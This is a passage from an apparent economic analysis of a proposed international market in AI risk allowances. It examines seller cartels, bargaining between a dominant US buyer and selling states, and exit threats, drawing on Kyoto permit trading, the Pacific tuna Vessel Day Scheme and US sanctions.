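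The case shows that a buyer may willingly overpay for permits if it earns the money back elsewhere. But the generators did not need to keep permits from anyone, and even a small buyer could have done the same. The strategy required a thinly traded market with widely differing prices, and a regulator who might question the bids. Montero also considers the more innocent explanation that generators in a hurry to sell electricity bargained badly for permits, but this doesn't fit well with Kolstad and Wolak's finding that permit prices affected bids differently from fuel prices. Holland and Moore separately found that some plants in this market held more permits than a competitive model predicts, but they did not establish why.

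### Which force would be stronger

One-sided restraint looks like the least likely outcome between security rivals, because the other country can buy the allowances that one leaves on the market. An agreement could give each country the same number of allowances as competition would, at a far lower price, so neither would lose ground to the other.

Such an agreement can survive a moderate denial value on both sides. If that value is 10 for each country, China would gain about 730 in the first year by cheating, instead of 480. But it would also lose more from a return to competition, about 550 a year, so the gain would be gone in sixteen months.

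The agreement is much more likely to break down if either government thinks a one-year lead could decide the contest, for example because the first country to develop a far more capable AI could stop the other from catching up. The threat of higher prices next year would then do little to deter that government. Delays in detecting purchases, or secret AI projects that used no allowances, would weaken the agreement for similar reasons.

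Comparing what foreign sellers receive for an allowance with what American companies pay each other for one at home would be a better test of which force is stronger than looking at the price alone, since a high price might only mean that developers have valuable uses for the allowances. Under ordinary competition, the home and foreign prices are equal. If Washington is holding the price down, the home price is higher. With import limits of 49 and 9, for example, an allowance is worth 47 in the United States and almost nothing abroad. If Washington is buying to hold China back, the foreign price is higher. With a denial value of 29, sellers receive 66 for an allowance that American companies value at 37, and the government has to pay the difference.

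The test could miss both motives if they cancelled out. Researchers could then look at periods when China could not buy for some unrelated reason, such as a financial crisis. If the United States wanted allowances only for its own developers, it would buy more as the price fell. If it bought fewer, it had probably been bidding partly to keep them from China. Allowances that a government bought but did not use would be harder to interpret, because the government might have wanted to deny them to a rival or to make the world safer.

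## When a cartel of selling states would work

States with idle allowances could also coordinate. They could agree to sell fewer allowances or to set a reserve price, the lowest price at which any of them would sell. But each state would be tempted to let the others hold back while it sold freely.

### What a cartel would charge

Suppose that in the one-buyer case every state with idle allowances joins a sellers' cartel, and American companies take the price as given. (As before, all values are invented.) The United States already has 4 allowances. If the cartel sells it *s* more, the last one is worth

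100 − (4 + *s*) = 96 − *s*.

If the cartel sells *s* allowances, the price is 96 − *s*, so the cartel earns *s* × (96 − *s*). Each extra sale brings in the price of one allowance but lowers the price of all the others by 1. Revenue is highest at *s* = 48, where the price is also 48. The cartel then earns 2,304 and leaves 11 of its 59 idle allowances unsold.

| One-buyer case (invented values) | Buyer uses its market power | Competition | Sellers' cartel |
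|---|---|---|---|
| Price | almost 0 | 37 | 48 |
| Allowances sold | 59 | 59 | 48 |
| Sellers receive | almost 0 | 2,183 | 2,304 |
| Gain to the United States | almost 3,923.5 | 1,740.5 | 1,152 |
| Allowances used worldwide | 100 | 100 | 89 |

The cartel earns only 121 more than the sellers would under competition, or about 6 percent. The sellers gain eighteen times as much, 2,183, when they sell under competition instead of to a buyer that uses its market power. They therefore have far more to gain from keeping the price from falling to zero than from raising it above 37. If they could all hold to a reserve price of 37, they would gain the full 2,183 and still sell every allowance.

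Withholding adds so little because the sellers have 59 idle allowances, not many more than the 48 that the cartel wants to sell. If they had 79, competition would push the price down to 17 and they would earn 1,343, so a cartel would bring them 961 more. With 48 or fewer, the cartel would have no reason to withhold any. It would also have no reason to do so in the two-buyer case if both buyers take the price as given, because with China's demand added, its income would peak at sales of 64.5 allowances, more than the 59 it has.

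When the cartel in the one-buyer case withholds 11 allowances, the world runs 11 percent less risk than the cap permits. By the usual accounting this is a loss of 467.5, because American developers valued those allowances at between 37 and 48 each. That figure excludes any value the lower risk has for everyone else. The reduction is permanent only if the unsold allowances expire or the cartel cancels them, because otherwise a later government could sell them.

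### How large the cartel must be

Some states would probably stay out. Suppose the members hold *m* idle allowances and the outsiders sell all of theirs. If the members also sold everything, the price would be 37, and each allowance they withhold raises it by 1. By selling *s* of their *m* allowances, they earn

*s* × (37 + *m* − *s*).

This is highest when *s* = (37 + *m*)/2, which is less than *m* only if *m* is greater than 37. A smaller cartel would do best to sell everything it has, so forming it would make no difference.

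The members would therefore need to hold more than 37 of the 59 idle allowances. The share of the world's population they would need depends on which countries have the idle allowances. If every country outside the United States and China left about three-quarters of its allowances idle, the member countries would need to contain about half of the world's population. But poorer countries without frontier developers would leave nearly all of theirs idle, so a cartel of such countries might need only about 38 percent.

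The table shows both ways of counting for some existing groups, using rounded population shares. ASEAN is the association of South-East Asian states.

| Members | Share of world population | Idle allowances, same proportion everywhere | Idle allowances, members use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and the African Union | 37% | 28 | 37 |
| India, the African Union and ASEAN | 45% | 34 | 45 |
| The same, plus Latin America and the Caribbean | 53% | 40 | 53 |
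| African Union, ASEAN, Latin America and the Caribbean | 35% | 26 | 35 |
| The same, plus Pakistan and Bangladesh | 40% | 30 | 40 |

It is hard to form an effective cartel without India. The last group in the table passes the threshold only on the more generous count, and it would then earn about 2 more than under competition. Each of these groups would also have to act as one seller, and the African Union alone has 55 members with very different needs for money.

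Even a cartel of every seller except India would gain very little. India has about 17 of the idle allowances, and the others have 42. The cartel would sell 39.5 of its 42 at a price of 39.5 and earn 1,560, only 6 more than under competition. India would sell all 17 at the same price and earn 42.5 more than under competition.

If India joined the cartel and the members divided their income in proportion to idle allowances, India would receive 664. Outside the cartel it would receive 672, so it would do slightly better by staying out. Because its absence would cost the other sellers 80, they could offer India a larger share and still gain, and India would have good reason to ask for one.

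A much smaller group could still rescue the price from near zero. Suppose again that the United States uses its market power but has to pay every seller the same price. A group with *m* idle allowances refuses to sell below a reserve price. Its allowances are worth *m* × (37 + *m*/2) to the United States, but to get them the United States must pay the reserve price for all 59. It will therefore accept a reserve price of up to

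*m* × (37 + *m*/2) / 59.

For India alone, this again gives a limit of about 13. For India and the African Union together, the limit is about 34 if African states use none of their allowances and India uses one. Together they could recover most of the competitive price, but they are too small to push the price above it.

The states outside this group would receive the same price without having to refuse anything. If the United States can pay different sellers different prices, however, it could buy the outsiders' allowances for almost nothing and pay a higher price only to the group, so states would lose by staying out.

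### Why members leave

In 1983 the economist Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors proposed a test of whether a cartel can last. A cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining. The test assumes that a member considering leaving knows the remaining members would adjust their sales to suit the smaller cartel.

Suppose 59 states have one idle allowance each. If all of them join the cartel and share the income equally, each receives 39. If one leaves, the other 58 still withhold enough to keep the price at 47.5, and the state that left sells its allowance at that price. Every member has the same incentive to leave. The largest cartel that no member would gain by leaving has 38 members and raises the price from 37 to 37.5. Each of the 21 outsiders gains 0.5, while each member gains less than 0.01.

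Small states have the strongest incentive to leave. A state with one allowance raises its income by more than a fifth if it leaves the full cartel. India gains only about 1 percent, because its departure sharply lowers the price of the 17 allowances it has to sell.

The members could threaten to go back to selling everything if anyone left. This threat is weak when the buyer is a price taker. A state with one allowance would gain about 8.5 in the first year by leaving and then lose about 2 a year, so the losses would take about four years to cancel the gain. If the price would fall close to zero without the cartel, the same state would lose 39 a year. A cartel that protects its members from a dominant buyer should therefore be easier to hold together than one that only adds a few percent to a competitive price.

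### When the buyers react

A cartel may also fail because other traders respond to it. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds showed in 1983 that when a few companies each decide how much to sell, a merger between some of them can leave those companies worse off. Suppose three states face the American demand from the one-buyer case, and each has more idle allowances than it would want to sell. Acting separately, each sells 24 at a price of 24 and earns 576. If two of them form a cartel, the cartel and the third state each sell 32 at a price of 32. The cartel earns 1,024, which is 512 per member, so its members earn less than they did separately.

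The cartel's two members together earn 1,024, down from 1,152 before they joined forces. They cut their combined sales from 48 to 32, but the outsider responds by selling 8 more, and its income rises from 576 to 1,024. If all three sellers joined, there would be no outsider to increase its sales, and their total income would rise from 1,728 to 2,304.

With only one buyer, this problem does not arise, because the outsiders already sell everything they have. But the buyer can also react, and if it does, even a cartel of all the large sellers may lose money.

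Godal and Meland (2006), in *Coalition formation and strategic permit trade under the Kyoto Protocol*, simulated the carbon market for 2010 without the United States, which had rejected the treaty. They took the cost of cutting emissions from MERGE, a model of energy and the economy, and divided its regional figures among countries. They assumed that a country could influence the price if it would make at least 10 percent of the sales or purchases in a competitive market. This gave three large sellers (Russia, Ukraine and Poland) and three large buyers (the European Union, Japan and Canada). The other 13 countries took the price as given.

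The countries together had more permits than they needed, thanks to Russian and Ukrainian hot air, so the competitive price was zero. With six large traders acting separately, it was $53 per tonne of carbon. Godal and Meland then let various countries act together:

| Who acts together | Price per tonne of carbon | Effect on the members, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $53 | |
| Any two of the large sellers | $64 | lose $0.2 billion |
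| All three large sellers | $79 | lose $0.3 billion |
| All three large buyers | $0 | lose $2.3 billion |
| Russia and the European Union | $13 | gain $20.3 billion |

When all three sellers form a cartel, they withhold more permits and the price rises. The large buyers respond by buying even less, so the sellers sell too few permits for the cartel to be profitable. The same cartel is profitable in the model if the buyers instead take the price as given. So is a cartel of Russia and either of the other two sellers, though the seller left out earns more than the members. Godal and Meland (2010), in *Permit Markets, Seller Cartels and the Impact of Strategic Buyers*, point out that earlier studies had typically found a cartel of former Soviet countries to be quite profitable, and that this finding depends on passive buyers. According to its abstract, *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in the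 Permit Market* (Hagem 2013) likewise concludes that a country's gain from manipulating the price depends on whether other strategic traders are on its own side of the market or the opposite side.

All nine possible pairs of one large buyer and one large seller gain by acting together, by between $3.6 billion and $20.3 billion a year. When the European Union and Russia act separately, the European Union holds back purchases and Russia holds back sales, which leaves both worse off. Together they can move Russia's spare permits to where they save the most money.

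Godal and Meland also apply a version of d'Aspremont's test that lets members pay each other. They find three stable groups, each containing the European Union, Japan, Canada and Russia, plus Ukraine, Poland or both. The market price falls to zero and nobody cuts emissions. The buyers might still pay Russia up to $13 billion a year to take part. Beyond that, it would be cheaper to replace Russia with whichever smaller seller was still outside.

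These results come from a model in which the large traders face a very small group of price-takers. In the simulation without cartels, Russia has about 250 million tonnes more than it needs and sells only 7 million, because each further million tonnes would lower the price by more than $7. Montero distrusts Cournot's approach under these conditions.

The choice of which countries count as large also greatly affects the results. In *Strategic markets in property rights without price-takers*, Godal (2005) moved countries one by one from the price-taking group to the strategic group, in a version of the Kyoto market that still included the United States. When the United States became strategic, trade fell by about 35 million tonnes of carbon. When Australia, a much smaller trader, became the twelfth strategic country, trade fell by about 87 million tonnes. Godal found no satisfactory way to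 decide which countries to treat as strategic.

The exact losses in the Kyoto simulation are therefore not very reliable. But the simulation shows that a forecast of large cartel profits can depend entirely on assuming that buyers will not respond. The American government would be well placed to react to a cartel of risk-allowance sellers, and India or another large seller might find a private deal with Washington more attractive than belonging to the cartel. Such deals would also bring idle allowances back into use, so total risk would rise towards the cap.

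### Pacific tuna

Eight small states have made a similar arrangement work for nearly two decades. The Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu are the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA). Foreign fleets catch much of the tuna in their waters with purse seines, large nets that close around a whole school. More than half of the world's skipjack tuna comes from these waters, according to RNZ's *PNA fishing access costs rise* (2015).

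Since December 2007, the members have used the Vessel Day Scheme to limit the number of days on which purse seiners may fish (PNA 2010). Its present rules, in PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025), resemble those of a market for risk allowances in several ways. The members set a total number of fishing days each year and divide it among themselves by a secret formula. They sell days to fleets and can transfer them to each other. A ship longer than 80 metres uses one and a half days for each day it fishes, much as a more dangerous AI developer might need more allowances. Unused days expire at the end of the year.

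The expiry of fishing days ought to help the buyers, as it would with risk allowances. PNA's *Memorandum of Understanding on Minimum Bench Mark Fee for a Fishing Day* (2013) therefore set a minimum price of $6,000 a day for foreign fleets from 2014, so that the fleets could not undermine the members by "playing them off against each other". The memorandum calls this price non-negotiable and permits the members to tell each other about their negotiations, something that would get private companies into legal trouble in many countries.

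The members raised the minimum price of a fishing day to $8,000 in 2015. Their chief executive, Transform Aqorau, warned the United States that the members would not sign any later fishing treaty below that price, according to Samoa News' *PNA increases fishing day price to US$8,000 for 2015*. The American fleet eventually agreed to pay $12,600 a day for 2016, up from $9,380 in 2015, according to Saving Seafood. It also reports that fishing was limited to fewer than 45,000 days a year in 2015 and 2016.

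The best official revenue figures come from the Forum Fisheries Agency, which serves a wider group of Pacific states. Its *Economic and Development Indicators and Statistics* (Ruaia, Gu'urau and Reid, 2020) covers access fees for all members and all kinds of tuna fishing. The figures for 2011 and 2014 can be calculated from the growth rates it gives.

| Year | Minimum price of a purse seine day | Access fees, all members and fishing methods |
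|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $5,000 | about $176 million |
| 2014 | $6,000 | about $370 million |
| 2018 | $8,000 | $512 million |
| 2019 | $8,000 | $550 million |

Most of this money comes from the Vessel Day Scheme. SeafoodSource's *PNA posts record-setting USD 500 million in revenues for 2018* (2019) reports $500 million in revenue from the scheme alone in 2018. Ruaia and colleagues find that purse seine fees rose from around 6 percent of the value of the catch in 2011 to around 20 percent or more from 2015, so the increase in revenue did not come from more valuable fish.

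The size of this jump is somewhat uncertain because part of it comes from a change in how the agency estimated fees. Where a government had published no figures, the agency assumed that fees before 2012 were 6 percent of the catch value, and from 2012 it multiplied the available days by the minimum price. But the American contract shows that at least one large buyer did pay much more, and the agency understood that days sold for $9,000 to $14,000 in 2019. These prices are well above the minimum, which suggests that by then the limit on days was doing more than the minimum price to keep prices up.

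### Why the tuna scheme held

The scheme has only eight members, and they can check on each other, so a state that broke the rules could hardly expect the others not to notice. Every registered ship must transmit its position at least once an hour, and the scheme's administrator counts the days. A state that exceeds its limit by 100 days or more loses 120 percent of the excess from the next year's allocation.

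The scheme also has a purpose that outsiders accept. The regional fisheries commission (WCPFC), to which the main fishing nations belong, has told PNA members in its conservation rules to limit purse seine fishing through the scheme. The buyers' governments would find it awkward to attack a limit they had endorsed. A cartel of risk-allowance sellers might gain similar support if it made the world safer by cancelling its unsold allowances.

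The members would also suffer badly if the scheme broke down. Fishing revenue made up 71 percent of the Kiribati government's income in 2018, according to its *Fishing License Revenues* (2025). Depending on one source of money may still tempt a government to sell a few extra days. The scheme has not broken down so far, and ships used 3,349 days in November 2025, about the same as a year earlier, according to PNA (2026).

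The International Tin Agreement ended differently. Producing and consuming countries used export limits and a stockpile to hold up the price of tin. Brazil stayed out and greatly expanded its mines, while many drinks companies switched from tinplate to aluminium cans. The stockpile's managers kept buying tin until they ran out of money in October 1985, and the price fell by about half.

Unlike the tin producers, the sellers of risk allowances would not face new suppliers, because the cap fixes the number of allowances. But safer AI methods could reduce demand for allowances, as aluminium did for tin. Tuna fleets also partly avoided buying fishing days from the PNA states by fishing on the high seas, where those states have no control. The high-seas catch rose by over 70 percent in 2014 and 2015, and Ruaia and colleagues think the cost of fishing days was probably part of the reason.

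The PNA states sell to fleets from several countries, which compete for a limited number of fishing days. With one dominant buyer, the same rules would produce a lower price. Unsold days also leave fish in the sea to breed, so the members lose less by holding days back than a state that needed the money would lose by letting a risk allowance expire. A cartel of risk-allowance sellers would need dozens of members, many with only a few allowances and a strong temptation to leave.

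Enforcement is probably the most important difference. A fleet that wants skipjack has to enter the members' waters, where the members can arrest a ship that has not paid. American developers would be training their models at home. If the US government decided that the cartel's price was too high and let them carry on without allowances, the selling states would have no comparable way to stop them.

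## Bargaining between large buyers and organised sellers

If the selling states hold a cartel together and the American government buys on behalf of all its developers, the market has one seller and one buyer, which economists call a bilateral monopoly. A coal mine and the power station next door are in this position if hauling coal any farther would cost too much.

When a cartel sells to a government that buys for a whole country, supply and demand alone don't determine the price, because either side can refuse a price it dislikes. In the one-buyer case (all values are invented), the 59 idle allowances are worth 3,923.5 to the United States and nothing to the cartel. Any total payment between zero and 3,923.5 leaves both sides better off, so the average price could be anywhere from 0 to 66.5. The competitive price of 37 is in this range, but neither side has a particular reason to accept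 it.

The two sides should find it easier to agree on the quantity. When the cartel faced American companies that took the price as given, it sold only 48 allowances, because each extra sale lowered the price of the rest. A negotiated contract can set the quantity and the total payment together. If the two sides were about to settle on 48, they could add the other 11, which are worth 467.5 to the United States, and share the gain. Sensible bargainers would therefore trade all 59, and total risk would rise to the cap.

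### Nash's solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two bargainers would divide a gain. He started from four conditions. The bargainers should leave no gain unused, and they should do equally well if their positions are identical. The result should not depend on the units in which each side measures its gain, or on options that neither would have chosen anyway. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal.

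Let *T* be the total payment for the 59 allowances. The cartel gains *T* and the United States gains 3,923.5 − *T*, so the rule maximises

*T* × (3,923.5 − *T*).

The two factors have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal. The cartel therefore receives about 1,962, or 33 per allowance. This is 221 less than the sellers would earn under competition, but a dominant buyer would pay unorganised sellers almost nothing.

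### What moves the split

An even split assumes that delay hurts both sides equally. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargainers who take turns making offers. Each offers the other just enough to make accepting now as good as waiting to make a counter-offer, so an impatient opponent will settle for less. If offers follow each other quickly, the shares are in inverse proportion to the two sides' discount rates. With a rate of 5 percent for the United States and 15 percent for the sellers, the United States keeps 15/(5 + 15), or three-quarters of the gain. The sellers get about 981, or 17 per allowance. They could do better if a development bank lent them money to cover their expenses during the talks.

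If allowances expire at the end of the year, the talks have a deadline. Whoever makes the last offer before it has a big advantage, because the other side must either accept it or lose that year's gain.

Deadlock would hurt the United States badly, since its developers would have to manage with 4 allowances instead of 63. The sellers would lose money too, but they would be safer. With China using 17 allowances and the rest of the world 20, the world would run 41 units of risk instead of 100. Suppose each extra unit does the sellers' own citizens harm equivalent to 10. Selling 59 allowances then does 590 of harm, which the payment must cover first. Splitting the remaining gain of 3,333.5 evenly brings the payment to about 2,257, or 38 per allowance, slightly above the competitive price.

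### One negotiation or many

The sellers also gain from negotiating together even if they withhold no allowances. Suppose 59 states with one idle allowance each negotiated separately, and each expected the other 58 to reach a deal. Each state would then treat its own allowance as the sixty-third that the United States used, which would be worth 37 to the United States. An even split would give each state 18.5, or about 1,092 in total, which is 870 less than they would get from a joint negotiation. They would get more jointly because the United States would lose an average of 66.5 per allowance if it got none of the 59.

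Björnerstedt and Stennek's *Bilateral Oligopoly* models markets in which every buyer bargains with every seller over both price and quantity. They find that quantities are efficient however few traders there are, but different pairs agree on different prices. The price is close to the competitive one if each deal is a small part of both parties' business. A small state's deal with Washington would be a tiny part of American purchases but all of that state's sales, so its price could stay well below 37.

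Cartel members might also be tempted to make separate deals. Suppose the joint talks are deadlocked and India offers its 17 idle allowances on its own. They would be the first allowances the United States bought and would be worth about 1,488 to it. If the two countries split that value evenly, India would get 744, compared with 565 from a joint deal. The United States would pay this much only if it expected the deadlock with the other sellers to last, but a long deadlock is also when the cartel most needs its members to stay. In Godal and Meland's Kyoto simulation, private deals between a large buyer and a large seller were the most profitable combinations.

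A second buyer helps organised sellers less than it helps competing sellers. In the two-buyer case, suppose the cartel sells each country the number of allowances it would buy under competition and splits the gain from each deal evenly. The United States pays 35.7 each for 49.3 allowances, and China pays 28.2 each for 9.7. The cartel receives about 2,032, only 70 more than it would get from the United States alone. Under competition, China's entry was worth 570 to the sellers, because the two buyers bid against each other. The cartel could try to recreate this rivalry by offering the American share to China whenever talks with the United States stalled. But China has no use for more than 33 extra allowances at any price, so many of the 59 would go unsold.

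### Markets where everyone is strategic

With several large traders on each side, states might use an exchange instead of negotiating in pairs. *Bilateral Oligopoly, Private Information, and Pollution Permit Markets* (Malueg and Yates, 2009) models such an exchange. Every trader submits a schedule of how much it would buy or sell at each price, and a market maker finds the price at which purchases equal sales. Each schedule is a straight line that the trader can shift up or down, but the trader cannot change its slope.

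In an example with invented values, separate from the running one, a buyer with no allowances values its *q*th allowance at 100 − *q*, and a seller with 80 allowances values its *q*th at 80 − *q*. If both reported their values truthfully, they would trade 50 allowances at a price of 50 each.

The buyer gains by understating its value, which lowers the price, and the seller gains by overstating its own. The buyer ends up reporting 75 − *q* and the seller 105 − *q*, and they trade only 25 allowances. If the buyer raised its report by 1, it would get another half an allowance, worth 12.5 more to it than it would pay for that half. But the price of the 25 allowances it was already buying would rise by 0.5 each, costing it 12.5, so it would gain nothing overall.

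The price is still 50, because the two false reports are equally large and push it in opposite directions. But each side gains 937.5 instead of the 1,250 it would have gained if both had reported truthfully, so a quarter of the total gain is lost. This loss shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows. If *n* traders all have values that fall at the same rate, they trade (*n* − 1)/*n* of the competitive amount. Ten traders would trade 90 percent of it and lose about 1 percent of the gain.

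Montero suspects that the competitive price comes partly from the limits on the schedules, and wonders whether it would survive if traders chose the slope instead of the height. If freer schedules did allow many outcomes, regulators who saw a gap between firms' costs of reducing pollution and the permit price could not tell how much of it came from the initial allocation, and so would not know whether a different allocation would help.

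Dickson and MacKenzie (2016), in *Strategic trade in pollution permits*, point out that Malueg and Yates's model also requires every firm's cost of cutting pollution to rise at the same rate. Idle allowances don't fit this restriction, because they are worth nothing to their owners however many the owners keep.

In Dickson and MacKenzie's model, buyers hand money to a "trading post" and sellers hand it permits. The price is the total money divided by the total number of permits, so 1,000 in bids for 50 permits gives a price of 20, and each buyer receives permits in proportion to its bid. They find that the price generally differs from the competitive one, and that some firms may buy permits they would have sold under competition. There may be no trade if the possible gains are too small. With two identical buyers and two identical sellers, for example, each buyer's bidding raises the price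 it pays, so it stops when another permit is worth twice the price to it. Each seller stops when a permit is worth half the price to it. They will therefore trade only if buyers start out valuing permits more than four times as highly as sellers do.

If the United States were the only buyer, these trading rules would suit it very well. A lone buyer receives every allowance offered at the trading post, however little it pays, and a cartel of sellers could respond only by offering none. Sellers would therefore need to examine the design of the exchange closely.

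### Laboratory evidence

*Bilateral Oligopoly in Pollution Permit Markets* (Schnier, Doyle and colleagues, 2014) tested Malueg and Yates's type of model on human traders, in markets that varied in size and in how much the firms differed. Participants saw that they could gain by misreporting, but they misreported less precisely than the theory predicts. Larger markets were no more efficient than smaller ones, although the theory predicts that market power fades as the number of traders grows.

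*Market Power in Tradable Emission Markets* (Cason, Gangadharan and Duke, 2002) reports an experiment on a dominant seller. The experiment was based on a proposed market in nitrogen permits for Port Phillip Bay in Australia, where one sewage treatment plant produced about 94 percent of the nitrogen from identifiable sources such as pipes. In each of 24 sessions, students traded for ten rounds in a double auction like Carlén's. Every session had four buyers; half had one seller and half had two.

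Theory predicted a price between 391 and 512 under competition and 905 if the sellers fully used their market power. Prices started high but fell, and after the third round the average was not significantly different from 512. A second seller made no significant difference, though results varied so much between sessions that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Markets with a single seller still lost a good deal of the possible gains, and their efficiency was not significantly different from the 83 percent that monopoly theory predicts.

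Dominant buyers did better in an earlier experiment by Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby, which Cason and colleagues describe. One large trader faced ten small ones and knew their costs. By the last round, single sellers had achieved on average 40 percent of the price increase that theory predicted, while single buyers had achieved 166 percent of the predicted price cut. Godby thought that knowing the others' costs might have made the large traders more stubborn when small traders held out. The United States would know that most sellers have no use for their allowances, so this experiment is probably closer to the market for risk allowances. But when Cason and colleagues gave some of their large sellers similar information, it made no clear difference.

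Traders may also settle on a price simply because they expected it. In Søberg's *Asymmetric Information and International Tradable Quota Treaties*, several dominant traders bought and sold national quotas without knowing each other's true supply and demand. Most contracts were close to the price the traders had expected, even though the market-clearing price was different. If this also happens among governments, a widely quoted forecast could influence the price of risk allowances for years.

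None of these experiments had a cartel of governments facing a single government. The traders also could not leave the market, whereas a government can.

### Leaving the agreement

If the United States left the agreement, its developers could impose as much risk as they liked without paying for it. They would stop at 100 units, where one more unit would be worth nothing to them. The 96 units beyond the 4 allowances that the United States already has are worth

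½ × 96² = 4,608.

Leaving would give the United States 4,608 before subtracting what leaving costs it, which is more than the 3,923.5 that a deal creates in total. An even split would give it about 1,962, so it prefers the split only if leaving costs it at least 2,646 (4,608 − 1,962).

If *L* is below about 685, the United States will leave even if the sellers give it all 59 allowances for free. The cap would still limit it to 63 units, and the other 37 it would like to use are worth ½ × 37², or about 685.

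For higher values of *L*, the outcome depends on what happens when talks fail. If the United States would stay in the agreement while talks continue and leave only as a last resort, its threat to leave matters only if leaving would be better for it than the even split. In that case, the sellers have to offer just enough to keep it in. If failed talks instead lead straight to an American exit, the two sides divide only what a deal is worth compared with that exit, and the sellers get half of a smaller sum.

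| Cost of leaving (invented values) | Sellers receive, exit as a last resort | Sellers receive, failed talks mean exit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | nothing, the United States leaves | nothing, the United States leaves |
| 1,000 | 316 | 158 |
| 2,000 | 1,316 | 658 |
| 2,646 | 1,962 | 981 |
| 4,608 | 1,962 | 1,962 |

Deadlock strengthens the position of sellers who worry about AI risk because it makes them safer, but a United States threat to leave weakens it, since total risk would then rise to 137 units even if every other country kept to its limit. If each unit again costs their citizens 10, an American exit does 370 more harm than a deal would. In the first row of the table, the sellers would be better off giving the United States all 59 allowances and paying it another 185 to stay than letting it leave.

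Only other countries' reactions can make leaving harmful to the United States in this sense. The danger to Americans themselves is not a reason to stay, because a government worried about it could leave, still hold its developers to 63 units, and pay nobody.

Selling countries could impose tariffs on AI products from countries outside the agreement, or block them entirely. Losing India's market would seriously hurt American companies, although Indian customers would suffer too. Countries that make chips or the machines to produce them could cut off supplies. The Netherlands and Taiwan could probably do more damage this way than all of Africa could with tariffs, but they would have very few allowances to sell, and both rely on American protection. Other governments might also become less willing to cooperate on matters such as defence or trade.

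If the United States left, China's reaction might matter most, because China would have little reason to respect its own limit. Losing that limit could easily be the biggest drawback of leaving for an American government that fears a Chinese lead, though one that expected to win an unrestricted race might not see it as a drawback at all.

### The American rejection of Kyoto

The United States withdrew from a planned permit market in March 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol before it had taken effect. He argued that it would hurt the economy and that it exempted countries such as China and India. The effect on permit sellers was the same as if the United States had carried out a threat to leave, although Bush was not trying to get a lower price.

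Löschel and Zhang (2002), in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation*, estimated the consequences for 2010, after negotiations that had also loosened the remaining countries' targets. With the United States in the market, the competitive price would have been $41 per tonne of carbon, and the United States would have bought over 60 percent of the permits traded. Without the United States, the other buyers needed 298 million tonnes of permits, while the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had 352 million tonnes of hot air to sell.

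| | Price per tonne of carbon | Sellers' gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States in, competition | $41 | $17.5 billion |
| United States out, competition | $0 | $0 |
| United States out, only the former Soviet Union limits sales | $36 | $6.2 billion |
| United States out, both regions limit sales separately | $46 | $7.5 billion |
| United States out, sellers' cartel | $66 | $8.3 billion |

Even a complete cartel would have recovered less than half of what the sellers lost when their main customer left. This estimate may overstate the recovery, because the model assumes that the remaining buyers take the price as given.

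Böhringer and Löschel (2003), in *Market Power and Hot Air in International Emissions Trading*, find that after the American exit, the waste caused by the former Soviet Union's market power rose relative to the total cost of meeting the targets. It fell substantially in absolute terms because the remaining countries had much less to do. In an earlier version, *Market power in international emissions trading* (2001), they note that this market power had also become useful for the climate. It would not have changed total emissions with the United States in the treaty, but after the exit, only market power kept the emissions allowed under the treaty below what they would have been with no treaty.

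Estimates of the price depend on the model. *On the Consequences of the US Withdrawal from the Kyoto-Bonn Protocol* lets technology respond to climate policy and finds a smaller fall in the price than most other studies. Löschel and Zhang leave out sellers' ability to save permits for later. The actual price of national allowances was still well above zero in 2008.

The United States had little to lose by leaving the treaty, which contained no trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. In the same simulation, meeting its target would have cost it $15.9 billion a year, mostly for foreign permits. Canada ratified the treaty but withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. Its environment minister said staying would have meant sending about 14 billion Canadian dollars abroad.

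The American exit did strengthen Russia in the negotiations over the treaty's rules. The treaty could take effect only if countries responsible for at least 55 percent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent and Russia for 17.4 percent, so the American exit gave Russia a veto. Löschel and Zhang describe how Russia used this veto to reopen a deal that almost everyone else considered final, and raised its yearly credit for managing forests from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon. But the larger credit gave Russia more permits to sell in a market that already had too many.

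## Which states would be allowed to trade with each other

In every calculation so far, sellers could deal with whichever large buyer they liked. In practice, the United States might forbid its companies to buy from Iran or press India not to sell to China, and China could use similar tools. A state that can sell to only one large buyer is a captive seller, and one that can sell to both is an open seller. Captive sellers can't make the two buyers compete for their allowances, so it matters how many allowances these sellers would hold.

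### American sanctions

Primary sanctions forbid a country's own people and companies to deal with a target. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers most American sanctions, keeps a list of foreign people and organisations. Mondaq's *A Tale Of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026) explains that OFAC freezes the American property of those listed and forbids Americans to do business with them. The latest additions, in OFAC's *Iran Designations; Issuance of Cuba Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), were made on November 20 and concern Iran's oil sector.

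These rules would very probably cover risk allowances. According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a freeze applies to any property in which a listed party has an interest, including future and contingent interests. An American company would need a licence to buy an allowance from a listed Iranian ministry. National Law Review's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026) reports that OFAC now refuses licence applications related to Iran by default.

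Comprehensive sanctions ban nearly all trade with a country, whether or not the other party is on a sanctions list. At the end of November 2026, the United States applied them to Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and to some Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, which would have no national share. According to UN figures, Iran has about 93 million people, North Korea 27 million and Cuba 11 million. The three countries would together receive about 1.6% of allowances. The United States ended its comprehensive sanctions on Syria, which has about 26 million people, in 2025.

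Russia is not under comprehensive sanctions, but American rules issued in 2022 forbid most dealings with its central bank and finance ministry. While those rules remain in force, anyone in the United States would find it hard to pay the Russian government for allowances.

Secondary sanctions punish foreigners for doing business with a target, even if no American takes part. The usual penalty is losing access to American banks and markets. In September 2026, for example, the United States sanctioned VTB, one of Russia's largest banks, over its business in Iran. A law signed the same week allows tariffs of up to 100 percent on countries that import Russian oil or gas, according to *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

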